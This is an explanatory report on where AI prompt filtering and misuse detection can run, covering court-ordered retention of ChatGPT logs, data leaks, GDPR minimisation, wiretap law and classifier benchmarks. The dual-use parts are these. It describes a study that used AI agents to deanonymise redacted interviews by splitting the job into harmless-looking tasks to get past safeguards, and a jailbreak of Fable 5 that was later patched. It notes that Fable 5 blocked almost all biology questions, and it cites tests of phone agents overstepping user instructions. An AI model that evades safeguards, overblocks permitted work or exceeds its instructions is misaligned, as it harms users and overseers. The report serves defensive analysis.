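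| The provider's servers, before logging | Nothing | Full message on arrival; nameless question afterwards | Nameless question, unless the court has already made the provider keep originals | Nameless question from the logs; full message if the thief is inside the system when it arrives | Nameless question, if the terms allow training |
| An enclave that stores nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the enclave fails | Nothing | Nothing, unless the thief breaks the enclave while it is working | Nothing |

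The gateway gives the hospital the full message, but the hospital already has Maria Keller's medical records, so she loses little privacy. The nurse would lose much more if she were asking about her own health.

In the first three rows, a question that leaves out the patient's name may still identify the patient. The provider receives it at a particular time from an account that usually has an email address. Someone who also had the hospital's patient list could look for people with atrial fibrillation and kidney failure on the nurse's ward that day, and might find only one. A court can demand both sets of records, but a thief who has only the provider's logs can't make the comparison.

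The enclave leaves the least data behind, provided the hardware and software work as designed. The business schemes that store records with the customer only move the risk there. If such a scheme kept the nurse's message, a court or a thief could still get it from the hospital's storage.

### An order to keep deleted chats

The table's exception for courts comes from a lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles, and they objected that OpenAI was deleting some of the conversations.

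Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to deletion. On 13 May, in her *Order* (2025), Wang told the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

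According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI stored the data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to use it. Neither the company's privacy policy nor a user's choice to delete prevented the data from being kept.

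OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under a *Stipulation and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. It agreed to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to more than 80 website domains that the publishers had listed. By October, a chat deleted in July 2025 was therefore still under the hold if the user was in Ohio, but not if the user was in Germany.

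In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers that includes the Times, asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it broke the order by continuing to delete conversations and had destroyed or compressed billions since the lawsuit began. OpenAI disputes their account. The stipulation refers to data tables that OpenAI created to comply, so OpenAI preserved at least some of the data. Whichever side is right, someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 had no way to check whether it still existed.

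Deletion protected people when it happened in time. The publishers complain that OpenAI can't recover the chats it deleted, so those chats can't be handed over. But OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company holds even data marked for deletion for 30 days, so a court order can arrive after the user's request but before the data is erased.

### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. OpenAI (2025) says in a court brief that the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. The two sides settled on the 20 million that OpenAI had proposed. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts.

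OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that contained the publishers' work. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI proposed using software that labels a conversation's topic without showing the text. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She found that conversations unrelated to the news were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people use ChatGPT in general.

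District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with the chats.

OpenAI argued that its de-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but wasn't designed to remove private facts, such as a user's finances, medical details or immigration status. It pointed out that the Times had used a similar argument to avoid handing over its own staff's chats. It also cited a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published 650,000 people's searches without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in limiting what it gave its opponents,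 but the AOL case supports its point that removing names doesn't make text anonymous.

OpenAI compared the chats to thousands of wiretapped calls that another court had protected. Stein disagreed, partly because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. On that reasoning, a user's legal claim to privacy weakens once the provider receives the message. A filter on the provider's servers runs too late to prevent that, although it can reduce what the provider keeps.

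The first version of the sample, which OpenAI produced on 15 December 2025, was almost useless because an AI tool had added more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Wang told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less. OpenAI delivered a new version a week later, but the publishers say it still hid their names and web addresses, which they needed to find their articles.

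A nurse with a redactor on her own computer can choose how much to hide before she sends anything. In this lawsuit, a judge and the lawyers for two opposing companies made that choice for the users, who had no part in the case. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that tight access controls stop the publishers from copying or printing material unrelated to the case. These controls matter because showing the data to a group of lawyers under a confidentiality order is less dangerous than publishing it.

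Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to the News Plaintiffs, the company had collected 78 million conversations into a set by June 2023 and removed identifying details from them, to test how often its models repeat text. If nothing in such a copy shows whose chat it was, the company can't easily find and delete it when the user deletes the original.

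OpenAI itself now uses the sample as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because about a tenth of the chats they chose were missing and OpenAI had replaced them with others. In a similar case brought by music publishers, Anthropic produced five million conversations.

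### Warrants and leaks

Criminal investigators usually want one person's records rather than the large sample that a civil lawsuit needs. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for ChatGPT prompts. The suspected administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared two of his prompts. Both were harmless, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators asked OpenAI to identify the user who had typed them and to provide other records from the account, and the company supplied some data. The investigators had already learned enough from the undercover conversations to identify the suspect, so they may not have needed the chat records.

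Removing names from prompts gives limited protection against the police, because a provider that stores the text with an account number can search for the words and find the account. Investigators looking into a dosing error could ask the provider to find who typed the nurse's question this way, even though Maria Keller's name wasn't in it. Filtering out the patient's name protects the patient but does little for the nurse. If the prompt were processed in an enclave that stores nothing, there would be no text to search.

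Thieves can take stored records without a warrant, and sometimes providers leave the records open to anyone. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on the open internet with no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. If DeepSeek had removed names before writing the logs, the chats would have been much less useful to anyone who found them.

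In early 2026, 404 Media reported a larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to other companies' models. A badly configured database let a security researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. A filter at the model maker wouldn't have helped, because the exposed messages were on the app maker's servers. A filter on the user's phone would have protected the names it caught, wherever the messages went.

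In both cases the information came from a store of old messages. This is the best argument for filtering after ingestion, because a provider that deletes text quickly, or removes names before storing it, has less to leak. Two cases are too few to show how often leaks happen, and some leaks never become public.

### Studying chats without reading them

Providers have built ways to learn what people use their products for without having staff read the conversations. OpenAI told the court that it always removes identifying details before analysing the content of chats. When it studied a million ChatGPT messages, software sorted them and none of the researchers could read them.

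*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's system of the same name works. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes down a few features, such as the topic, while leaving out private details. Other software groups conversations with similar features. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person.

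An analyst might therefore see a group called "Questions about drug doses for patients with kidney disease" and its size. The nurse's question would add one to that number. If she were the only person asking about a rare disease, the minimum group size should keep her question out of the report.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, which is good evidence that its summaries describe what people talk about. Its privacy protection depends on the models following instructions and on the thresholds, with no mathematical guarantee.

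Clio also leaves the original conversations in storage. Anthropic used it to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. That required tracing a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Clio limits what an analyst sees in a report, but a court could still demand the stored conversations, or a thief could steal them, for as long as they are kept.

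### Redacted interviews that still identified people

Publishing redacted text is riskier than publishing group summaries. In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. An AI system called Anthropic Interviewer had conducted the interviews, and 125 of the participants were scientists.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI models with web search to examine 24 of the scientists' interviews. The models linked six of them to specific published work, which gave Li a list of likely authors each time and sometimes a single person. The attack needed only a few plain-language instructions. The models had safeguards against this kind of use, but Li got past them by splitting the job into small, harmless-looking tasks.

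The AOL reporters needed time and skill to identify one searcher, whereas Li's method needed little of either. A scientist who describes an unusual experiment to an interviewer is much easier to find than a nurse who asks one question about a common drug. A long series of chats from one account is more like the interview, because the user may mention a job, a town and an illness on different days. Redaction that looked adequate when a provider collected the chats may become inadequate as search tools improve, and the provider can't recall a data set after someone has downloaded it.

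### What it costs to add noise first

Minimum group sizes can also fail to protect privacy when someone compares two reports. If a provider reports 1,000 accounts asking about a rare disease in one week and 1,001 in the next, and you know that the only new account belongs to your neighbour, you learn that your neighbour asked about the disease.

Differential privacy, the guarantee behind the character-scrambling method, prevents this by adding random noise. One person's data can then change the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. Batan Arachchige and colleagues describe two versions. In the central version, a trusted party collects everyone's true data and adds noise to the result. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the collector.

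Suppose a provider wants to know how many of a million users have used its chatbot to ask about a particular illness. In the local version, each device tells the truth with probability p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is about 73% at ε = 1. Otherwise it gives the opposite answer. The provider knows p, so it can correct the total:

estimated number of "yes" = (reported "yes" − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Here n is the number of users. If 100,000 people have asked about the illness, the provider should receive about 315,150 "yes" reports. It subtracts the 268,940 it would expect if nobody had asked, and divides the remaining 46,210 by 0.462 to get 100,000.

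The number of "yes" reports varies by chance, typically by about 443, and the division increases that error. The general formula for the typical error (the standard deviation) is:

local error = √n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

With a million users and ε = 1, the error is about 960.

In the central version, the provider has the true answers and counts them exactly. One person can change the count by at most 1, so it needs only enough noise to hide a difference of 1. It draws one random number from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, called the Laplace distribution, and adds it to the count. The typical error is:

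central error = √2 / ε

If the provider protects people after receiving their answers, the typical error in the count at ε = 1 is about 1.4, however many users there are. Protecting people before the provider receives their answers makes the error about 680 times larger in this example.

The difference in error between the two methods hardly matters for a common trait, since the local method's error of 960 on a count of 100,000 is about 1%. If only 500 people had asked about the illness, the local method couldn't reliably tell that number from zero, while the central method would give a count within a few of 500. Providers looking for rare kinds of misuse have the same problem.

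The central version is more accurate, but it also exposes users more, because the provider holds a million true answers. Anyone who reads the published count learns almost nothing about one user, whereas a court or a thief could obtain the true answers. In the local version they would get only noisy answers, and any user could say that a "yes" was random.

Neither version solves the nurse's problem, because she wants an answer about one patient. Noise can cancel out when averaged over a million people, but not in a single question. If her computer applied ε = 1 to the whole message, any text it sent would be at most about 2.7 times as likely to come from her question as from any other message of the same length. The model would receive almost no information about what she was asking.

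Character scrambling works on single prompts only because its ε is much larger, at 5.5 per character. For a six-letter name such as "Keller", that adds up to 33, which limits what the scrambled name can reveal to a factor of e^33, or more than 200 trillion, and that is no practical limit. Central noise can't help either, because the model would have to read the real message before it could answer.

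## What data-minimisation law says about collecting first and filtering later

Under EU law, a provider that strips a patient's name from a message before logging it has still processed the name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines processing as any operation performed on personal data. Its examples include collection, erasure and destruction, as shown in *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of the text. The legal duties therefore begin when the clerk's discharge letter reaches the provider, even if a filter deletes the name a millisecond later.

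Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the rule on data minimisation, requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(e) lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Article 25 requires a company to build in safeguards both when it chooses how to process data and during the processing, taking account of cost and the state of the art, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 25 GDPR Data protection by design and by default*.

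None of these articles specifies where a filter must run. A provider that filters only its logs may satisfy the rule on storage, but it still has to justify receiving the name. Under Article 5(2), the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

Most of these duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. If the clerk uses an AI tool that the hospital has approved, the hospital is normally the controller and the AI company its processor, so the hospital has to consider minimisation when it picks the tool. But an AI company that keeps the letter for 30 days to look for attackers is pursuing its own purpose, which suggests it is a controller for that copy. This is one reason European customers find it awkward to approve storage by the provider, as The Next Web notes. If the clerk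 asks about her own blood test at home, the GDPR doesn't apply to her personal use, but it does apply to the company that answers.

### The necessity test

In a 2025 case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained when processing personal data is "necessary". A French rail company required people buying tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" so that it could address them accordingly. The Court said that processing is not necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less (the main passage is reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*). It held that personalising messages by gender was not essential to selling a ticket.

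Under this test, the model needs the diagnosis in the discharge letter to write a summary, but it usually doesn't need the name, because it can write about "Patient A" instead. If the provider intends to remove the name anyway, it has already accepted that it doesn't need it. Running the same detector on the clerk's laptop would catch the same names without the provider receiving them. OpenAI has released a free detector small enough to run in a browser, which makes it harder for a large provider to argue that filtering on the device is beyond the state of the art.

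The provider has some good reasons not to rely only on a filter on the device. That filter may be less effective, because a small detector may miss names that a bigger one on the server catches. An old phone may be too slow to run even the small detector. Sometimes the user needs the name, for instance in a letter addressed to the patient. These reasons can justify a second filter on the server, but they don't explain why a provider would offer none on the device.

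In the rail case, the Court held that a customer's right to object is irrelevant to whether the processing was necessary. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company can't show that it needs to keep chats by pointing to an opt-out setting.

### Schrems v Meta

In October 2024 the Court applied minimisation to Meta, which had collected far more data than it needed. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had sued the company, whose plug-ins on other websites reported which pages he visited. Some of those sites were for gay users, and he received advertising aimed at gay people, though he had never posted about his sexuality on Facebook. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a controller may not collect personal data indiscriminately or beyond what its purpose strictly requires.

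So the ruling restricts both collection and later use. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reports that the Court also relied on Article 25(2), which requires a company's default settings to limit data collection and other processing to what is necessary. A chatbot that sends the full text by default and leaves users to redact it by hand fits that rule badly.

The Court's formal answer to the Austrian court was narrower. Minimisation forbids a platform from targeting advertising with all the data it obtains "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type" (EUR-Lex, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, 2024). A safety log has a different purpose and usually a time limit. Anthropic's rule for its strongest models sets a 30-day limit but covers every prompt and reply, without distinction by type. OpenAI's scheme for business customers stores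 only flagged and sampled exchanges, which is closer to the selectiveness the Court wanted.

Meta also gathered data about Schrems from sites where he wasn't dealing with Meta, whereas a chatbot user types a message for the company's model to read. The ruling is therefore strong authority against keeping everything indefinitely, but weaker against receiving a message in order to answer it.

### What regulators have told AI developers

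Regulators' most detailed advice on collecting and filtering concerns *web scraping*, the automated copying of websites to train models. In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the report divides the process into stages, including collection and the filtering that follows, and assesses each under the GDPR.

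The taskforce suggested precise collection criteria that leave out certain kinds of data, or whole sources such as public social media profiles. In the next sentence, which 5 Essex Chambers quotes, it called for measures to delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. That sentence begins with "Furthermore", so the taskforce treated later filtering as an addition to selective collection. It also held that OpenAI must prove its safeguards work, according to DailyAI.

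The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) keep the same order. Before collecting, a developer should consider synthetic data, define what data it wants, and exclude sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data or clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards it could filter the data by pattern, anonymise it, or replace it with synthetic data. The Board adopted this version in July for public consultation, so the wording may change. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) gives 30 October as the deadline for comments.

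The guidelines cover data from outside sources, so they don't govern prompts directly. A scraper can also skip a website, but a chatbot company can't know in advance what a user will type, so the nearest equivalent is a filter or warning on the user's device. The taskforce also considered prompts, and Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes that OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" to use what people type and upload. Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a company may process data without consent if it or someone else has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's rights don't outweigh it. The necessity test therefore applies to prompts too.

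Article 9 gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its processing unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't on the list. For scraping, the Board suggests that an earlier ruling about search engines may help a developer who picks up such data incidentally. That ruling limited the operator's duties to what lay within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The developer would still have to take steps to prevent the collection and spread of the data. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about diagnoses that users type unprompted, but the argument would be weaker for a product that invites medical questions.

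### How long a safety log can last

When a company filters text after collecting it, the original stays in storage until the filter runs, and the company often keeps a second copy for safety. The case of Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, shows how the GDPR's storage limitation rule applies to such a copy. Digi copied customers' data into a test database. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that making the copy was lawful because testing was closely linked to the reason Digi held the data. But testing was still a separate purpose, and the justification for the copy ended when testing did, in April 2018. Digi kept the copy until September 2019.

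By this reasoning, the time limit for each store of prompts depends on what the store is for. A provider that says it needs 30 days to link an attacker's requests can't use that argument to keep the text for a year. Anthropic allows itself much longer periods for flagged chats and classifier scores, and each of these needs its own reason. An investigation into a particular account could be one, but a false alarm that a reviewer has dismissed would not.

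### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Osborne Clarke's copy, which marks the proposed edits to the GDPR, shows none to the definition of processing, data minimisation or storage limitation. The Commission did propose narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that can't identify the person it relates to.

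The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides have to negotiate. Until they finish, the existing GDPR applies.

Their text would bring back part of the idea through a new Article 25a. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that *pseudonymised* data, in which a code or false name replaces the real one, would not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the person, but would always remain personal for a company acting as a processor. If the hospital's software changed "Maria Keller" to "Patient A" before sending the letter to an independent AI company, the letter might then fall outside the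 GDPR for that company. A filter on the AI company's own servers couldn't achieve this, because the company would already have received the name. The article would therefore give the hospital a reason to redact early, unless the AI company is its processor.

Another new provision, Article 88 bis, would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. noyb, Schrems's campaign group, objects in *AI* that this would make such processing lawful almost automatically, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the provision more mildly, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. On this reading, the clause would settle which legal basis a company may use but leave the question of necessity open. noyb worries more about how companies would use the clause in practice. According to the EDPB's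 *Digital Omnibus*, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor had called a special provision unnecessary in February, since companies can already use legitimate interest in some cases.

The member states' text comes close to allowing companies to collect sensitive data first and filter it later. Training data could include health data that got there incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This could benefit a company that trains on users' chats, though it couldn't set out to gather diagnoses.

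### Maryland and California

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but some states limit data collection. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, restricts collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. For sensitive data, including health data, the company must show that collection is strictly necessary.

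Under Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, whether data collection is necessary depends on what the customer requested, whereas under the GDPR a company can name its own purpose and defend it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test has requested an answer, not 30 days of storage. However, the Act also lets companies detect security incidents and illegal activity, so a provider would probably defend its safety log under that exception. The Act doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it wouldn't cover what a clerk types at work.

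California's privacy regulations let a company collect what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a purpose that fits consumers' reasonable expectations. Regulators consider the minimum information needed, the possible harm to consumers, and safeguards such as automatic deletion after a set time. Filtering the data later is also a safeguard, so it counts in the company's favour. A company could therefore defend collecting first more easily under California's rules than under the Court of Justice's test.

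### Wiretap law and the gateway

American wiretap law creates the opposite incentive. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages on their way to someone else, but a message's intended recipient isn't intercepting it. Checking a prompt after it arrives is therefore fairly safe legally for the AI company. The hospital's gateway opens messages on their way to the company, which is the kind of conduct the Act was written to control.

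Employers can usually rely on an exception. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of a provider's rights and property. A hospital that tells staff in writing that it inspects traffic to AI sites has a good argument that they consented. de Mello Barreto cautions that it is often unclear whether a privacy policy alone establishes consent, so a notice that staff rarely see would offer less protection.

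California generally requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, and its law allows $5,000 in damages per violation. Lawsuits there often depend on when and how an outside vendor read the message. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI had monitored the calls to help the companies' agents. The judge let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI, whether or not it did so. Other judges have treated a vendor as the business's own recording device unless it actually used the data for itself.

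In another California case that year, *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a patient sued over Meta's tracking code on a clinic's website. The judge ruled for the clinic because the evidence didn't show that Meta had read the data while it was in transit.

These cases make the contract important for a hospital that buys its gateway from an outside firm, because a firm that may use prompts to improve its own products is at greater legal risk than one that may only apply the hospital's rules. Firms whose advertising scripts collect prompts from chatbot pages are at greater risk still, because users didn't choose the scripts and rarely know they are there. A filter on the clerk's laptop that sends nothing to anyone carries little of this risk. American law thus favours checks on the device or the provider's servers over checks at a gateway, while the GDPR favours the earliest point at which a check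 works.

### Duties to report and keep records

Some laws require a provider to keep data that it would otherwise have to delete under minimisation rules. In the United States, a provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve what it reported. The Next Web points out that zero data retention doesn't override this duty.

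The duty to report begins only once the provider has found something, so a provider that runs its model in an enclave, where it can't see the images, may have nothing to report. de Mello Barreto explains that the law doesn't require companies to look, which has helped it survive in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, and a company that the government forces to search may count as its agent. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". de Mello Barreto warns that a duty only to report can discourage companies from looking, and that they might move to models on users' devices. The EU has long argued over whether to go further than the American rule.

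De Mello Barreto also considers a duty to keep records, modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and the government needed legal process to see the records. Chats reveal far more than bank transfers, so he thinks a rule covering every conversation might not be upheld. A narrower rule could target attempts to get help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and require deletion after a fixed period.

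Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It has also required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which a company can follow by checking the current conversation, without a long-term log. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to keep automatic logs of events for at least six months, but an amendment in force since July has postponed the deadline. None of these laws requires a provider to store every prompt.

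Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR also requires a company to protect personal data against unauthorised access, which may mean keeping some records of who used an account. But the company must also protect every prompt it stores, so this duty can support a short log of account activity more easily than a long archive of text.

### Testing both readings

On the stricter reading of EU law, filtering after collection breaches data minimisation whenever an earlier filter could do the job. This reading is largely right for removing names, because an earlier filter can remove them just as well and fewer parties see them. The provider's remaining arguments are about small differences in accuracy and about old devices.

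The argument is weaker for misuse detection, because the person under suspicion can remove a check from his own laptop. An earlier check would not be "just as effective", so the Court's test doesn't rule out the later one. An earlier check also isn't always less intrusive. A hospital that moves the check to its gateway keeps a patient's name from the AI company, but it starts reading the clerk's private questions and needs its own justification for that.

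On the more permissive reading, safety is a purpose that can justify collection. The GDPR supports this in principle, since Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties, and the possible victims of a cyberattack have an obvious interest in stopping it. A classifier that judges each request as it arrives and keeps nothing passes the necessity test fairly easily. The main legal argument against it is that the same classifier could run in an enclave, which Meta has shown to be possible. The word "reasonably" in the Court's test allows for argument about the cost of moving a very large model into an enclave.

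Storing text for thirty days is harder to justify. Under Article 5(2) the company has to show that the records catch attacks that its immediate checks miss, and Anthropic hasn't yet shown this for customers who previously had zero retention. OpenAI offers a scheme in which businesses hold the records themselves, and Anthropic announced a similar one, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. If such a scheme works as well as storage by the provider, it is the less intrusive option, and Anthropic will find it difficult to insist on holding the text of any business willing to use it. Individuals have no such scheme, so the case for the provider keeping a short log is stronger for personal accounts.

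Collecting text for safety doesn't justify using it for other purposes. A provider that collects chats to catch attackers and then trains a model on them needs a separate reason for the training, and that reason must also pass the necessity test.

The permissive reading is weakest for health data. Under one of Article 9's exceptions, the clerk might give explicit consent for a company to keep questions about her own blood test, but she can't consent on behalf of Maria Keller. The hospital can rely on the exception for medical care when it uses software to summarise a discharge letter, but an AI company that keeps the letter to look for hackers isn't providing medical care.

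## How reliable a check is in each place

Under the Court of Justice's necessity test, a company has to use the less intrusive check if it works about as well. Researchers can measure whether a check on a phone works as well as one on a provider's servers. For misuse detection, this depends mainly on five factors.

| | User's device | Organisation's gateway | Provider's servers | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
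| Can the person under suspicion alter the check? | Yes, with some effort | No, but they can switch to their own phone | No | No |
| How large a classifier can run? | About two billion parameters on a recent phone | Whatever the organisation can afford | Any size, and it can use the model's own activations | Much the same, at extra cost |
| How much context does it have? | What is on the device | One organisation's requests | The conversation, plus other requests if the provider keeps records | The conversation |
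| How fast can its maker update it? | When each device installs the update | When the organisation installs it | At once, for everyone | Once the new version is in the public log |
| What happens when it fails? | If the user removes it, everything goes through | The organisation decides | The provider decides | The phone sends nothing if it can't verify the enclave |

### Tampering and updates

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report by security researchers on scanning phones for illegal material, explains why a check is weaker when the suspect has a copy of it. People can disable a scanner or choose a device without one, and anyone can take the software apart and experiment on it in private. After people found that iPhones already contained NeuralHash, Apple's program for matching child abuse images, outsiders took barely two weeks to work out how it functioned. A provider that runs its classifier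 on its own servers never has to hand it over. An attacker can still test the classifier by sending messages, but the provider can notice and close the account.

Providers can also repair their own classifiers quickly. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that took about two weeks to train. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

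Reducing false alarms took longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Someone who asked it to explain a blood test would probably have got the answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% by August, after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it.

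In both cases, training and testing took most of the time, and a check on phones would need them too. Delivering the update to phones adds a delay, which is short on phones that update automatically and indefinite on those that don't. For an enclave, the added delay comes from the public log.

### Small classifiers against large ones

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers of single prompts on 5,761 harmful messages and 600 harmless ones. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to label about 97,000 other prompts, then trained much smaller models to imitate it.

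*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a small model on a phone to check an AI agent that operates the phone's apps. Each of its 210 harmful cases, such as a payment to the wrong person, is paired with a harmless one in which the user had authorised the same action.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a server-side probe, like the one that screens Fable 5's traffic, on long sessions in which agents did security work. The model was Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and is made by their company, Reflection AI.

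| Test | Classifier | Harm caught | False alarms | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.6% | 4.8% | Seconds without a graphics card |
| | Small language model, 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.13 seconds on a desktop processor, in compressed form |
| | DistilBERT, 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.02 seconds on the same processor |
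| An agent's actions (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| | Model on the phone, 2 billion | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.7 seconds |
| Hacking sessions (Alfano and colleagues) | Kimi K3, a separate model reading the text | 72.7% | Set to 5% at most | Extra model calls |
| | Probe inside Beam | 93.1% | Set to 5% at most | 0.6% less output, plus one graphics chip |

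Size made little difference on single prompts. The half-billion-parameter model nearly matched the classifier it had learned from, and though it raised fewer false alarms, the difference is within the margin of error. Speed wasn't a problem either. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) measured an average delay of about 135 milliseconds for a prompt filter on three phones. But all three classifiers in the first test missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The test also compared the small models with Llama Guard 3, a medium-sized model from 2024, rather than with the best model a provider could run.

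The gap was much wider when the check had to follow a task over many steps. The model on the phone let 19% of harmful actions go ahead, compared with 3.4% for Gemini, and interrupted harmless tasks about twice as often. The share caught in the table is lower than these figures imply because it counts an action as caught only if the model both labelled it unsafe and blocked it. The phone model also used 3.7 gigabytes of memory, a large share of what most phones have. These cases involve agents that overstep their user's instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about users who mean harm.

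Part of the difficulty is that a model this small can take in only a few recent steps of the conversation, so Zhang and colleagues trained it to keep notes on what the user had authorised and what the agent had already done. In a separate comparison, removing the notes cut the share of harmful actions caught from 83% to 73% and raised false alarms from 21% to 36%.

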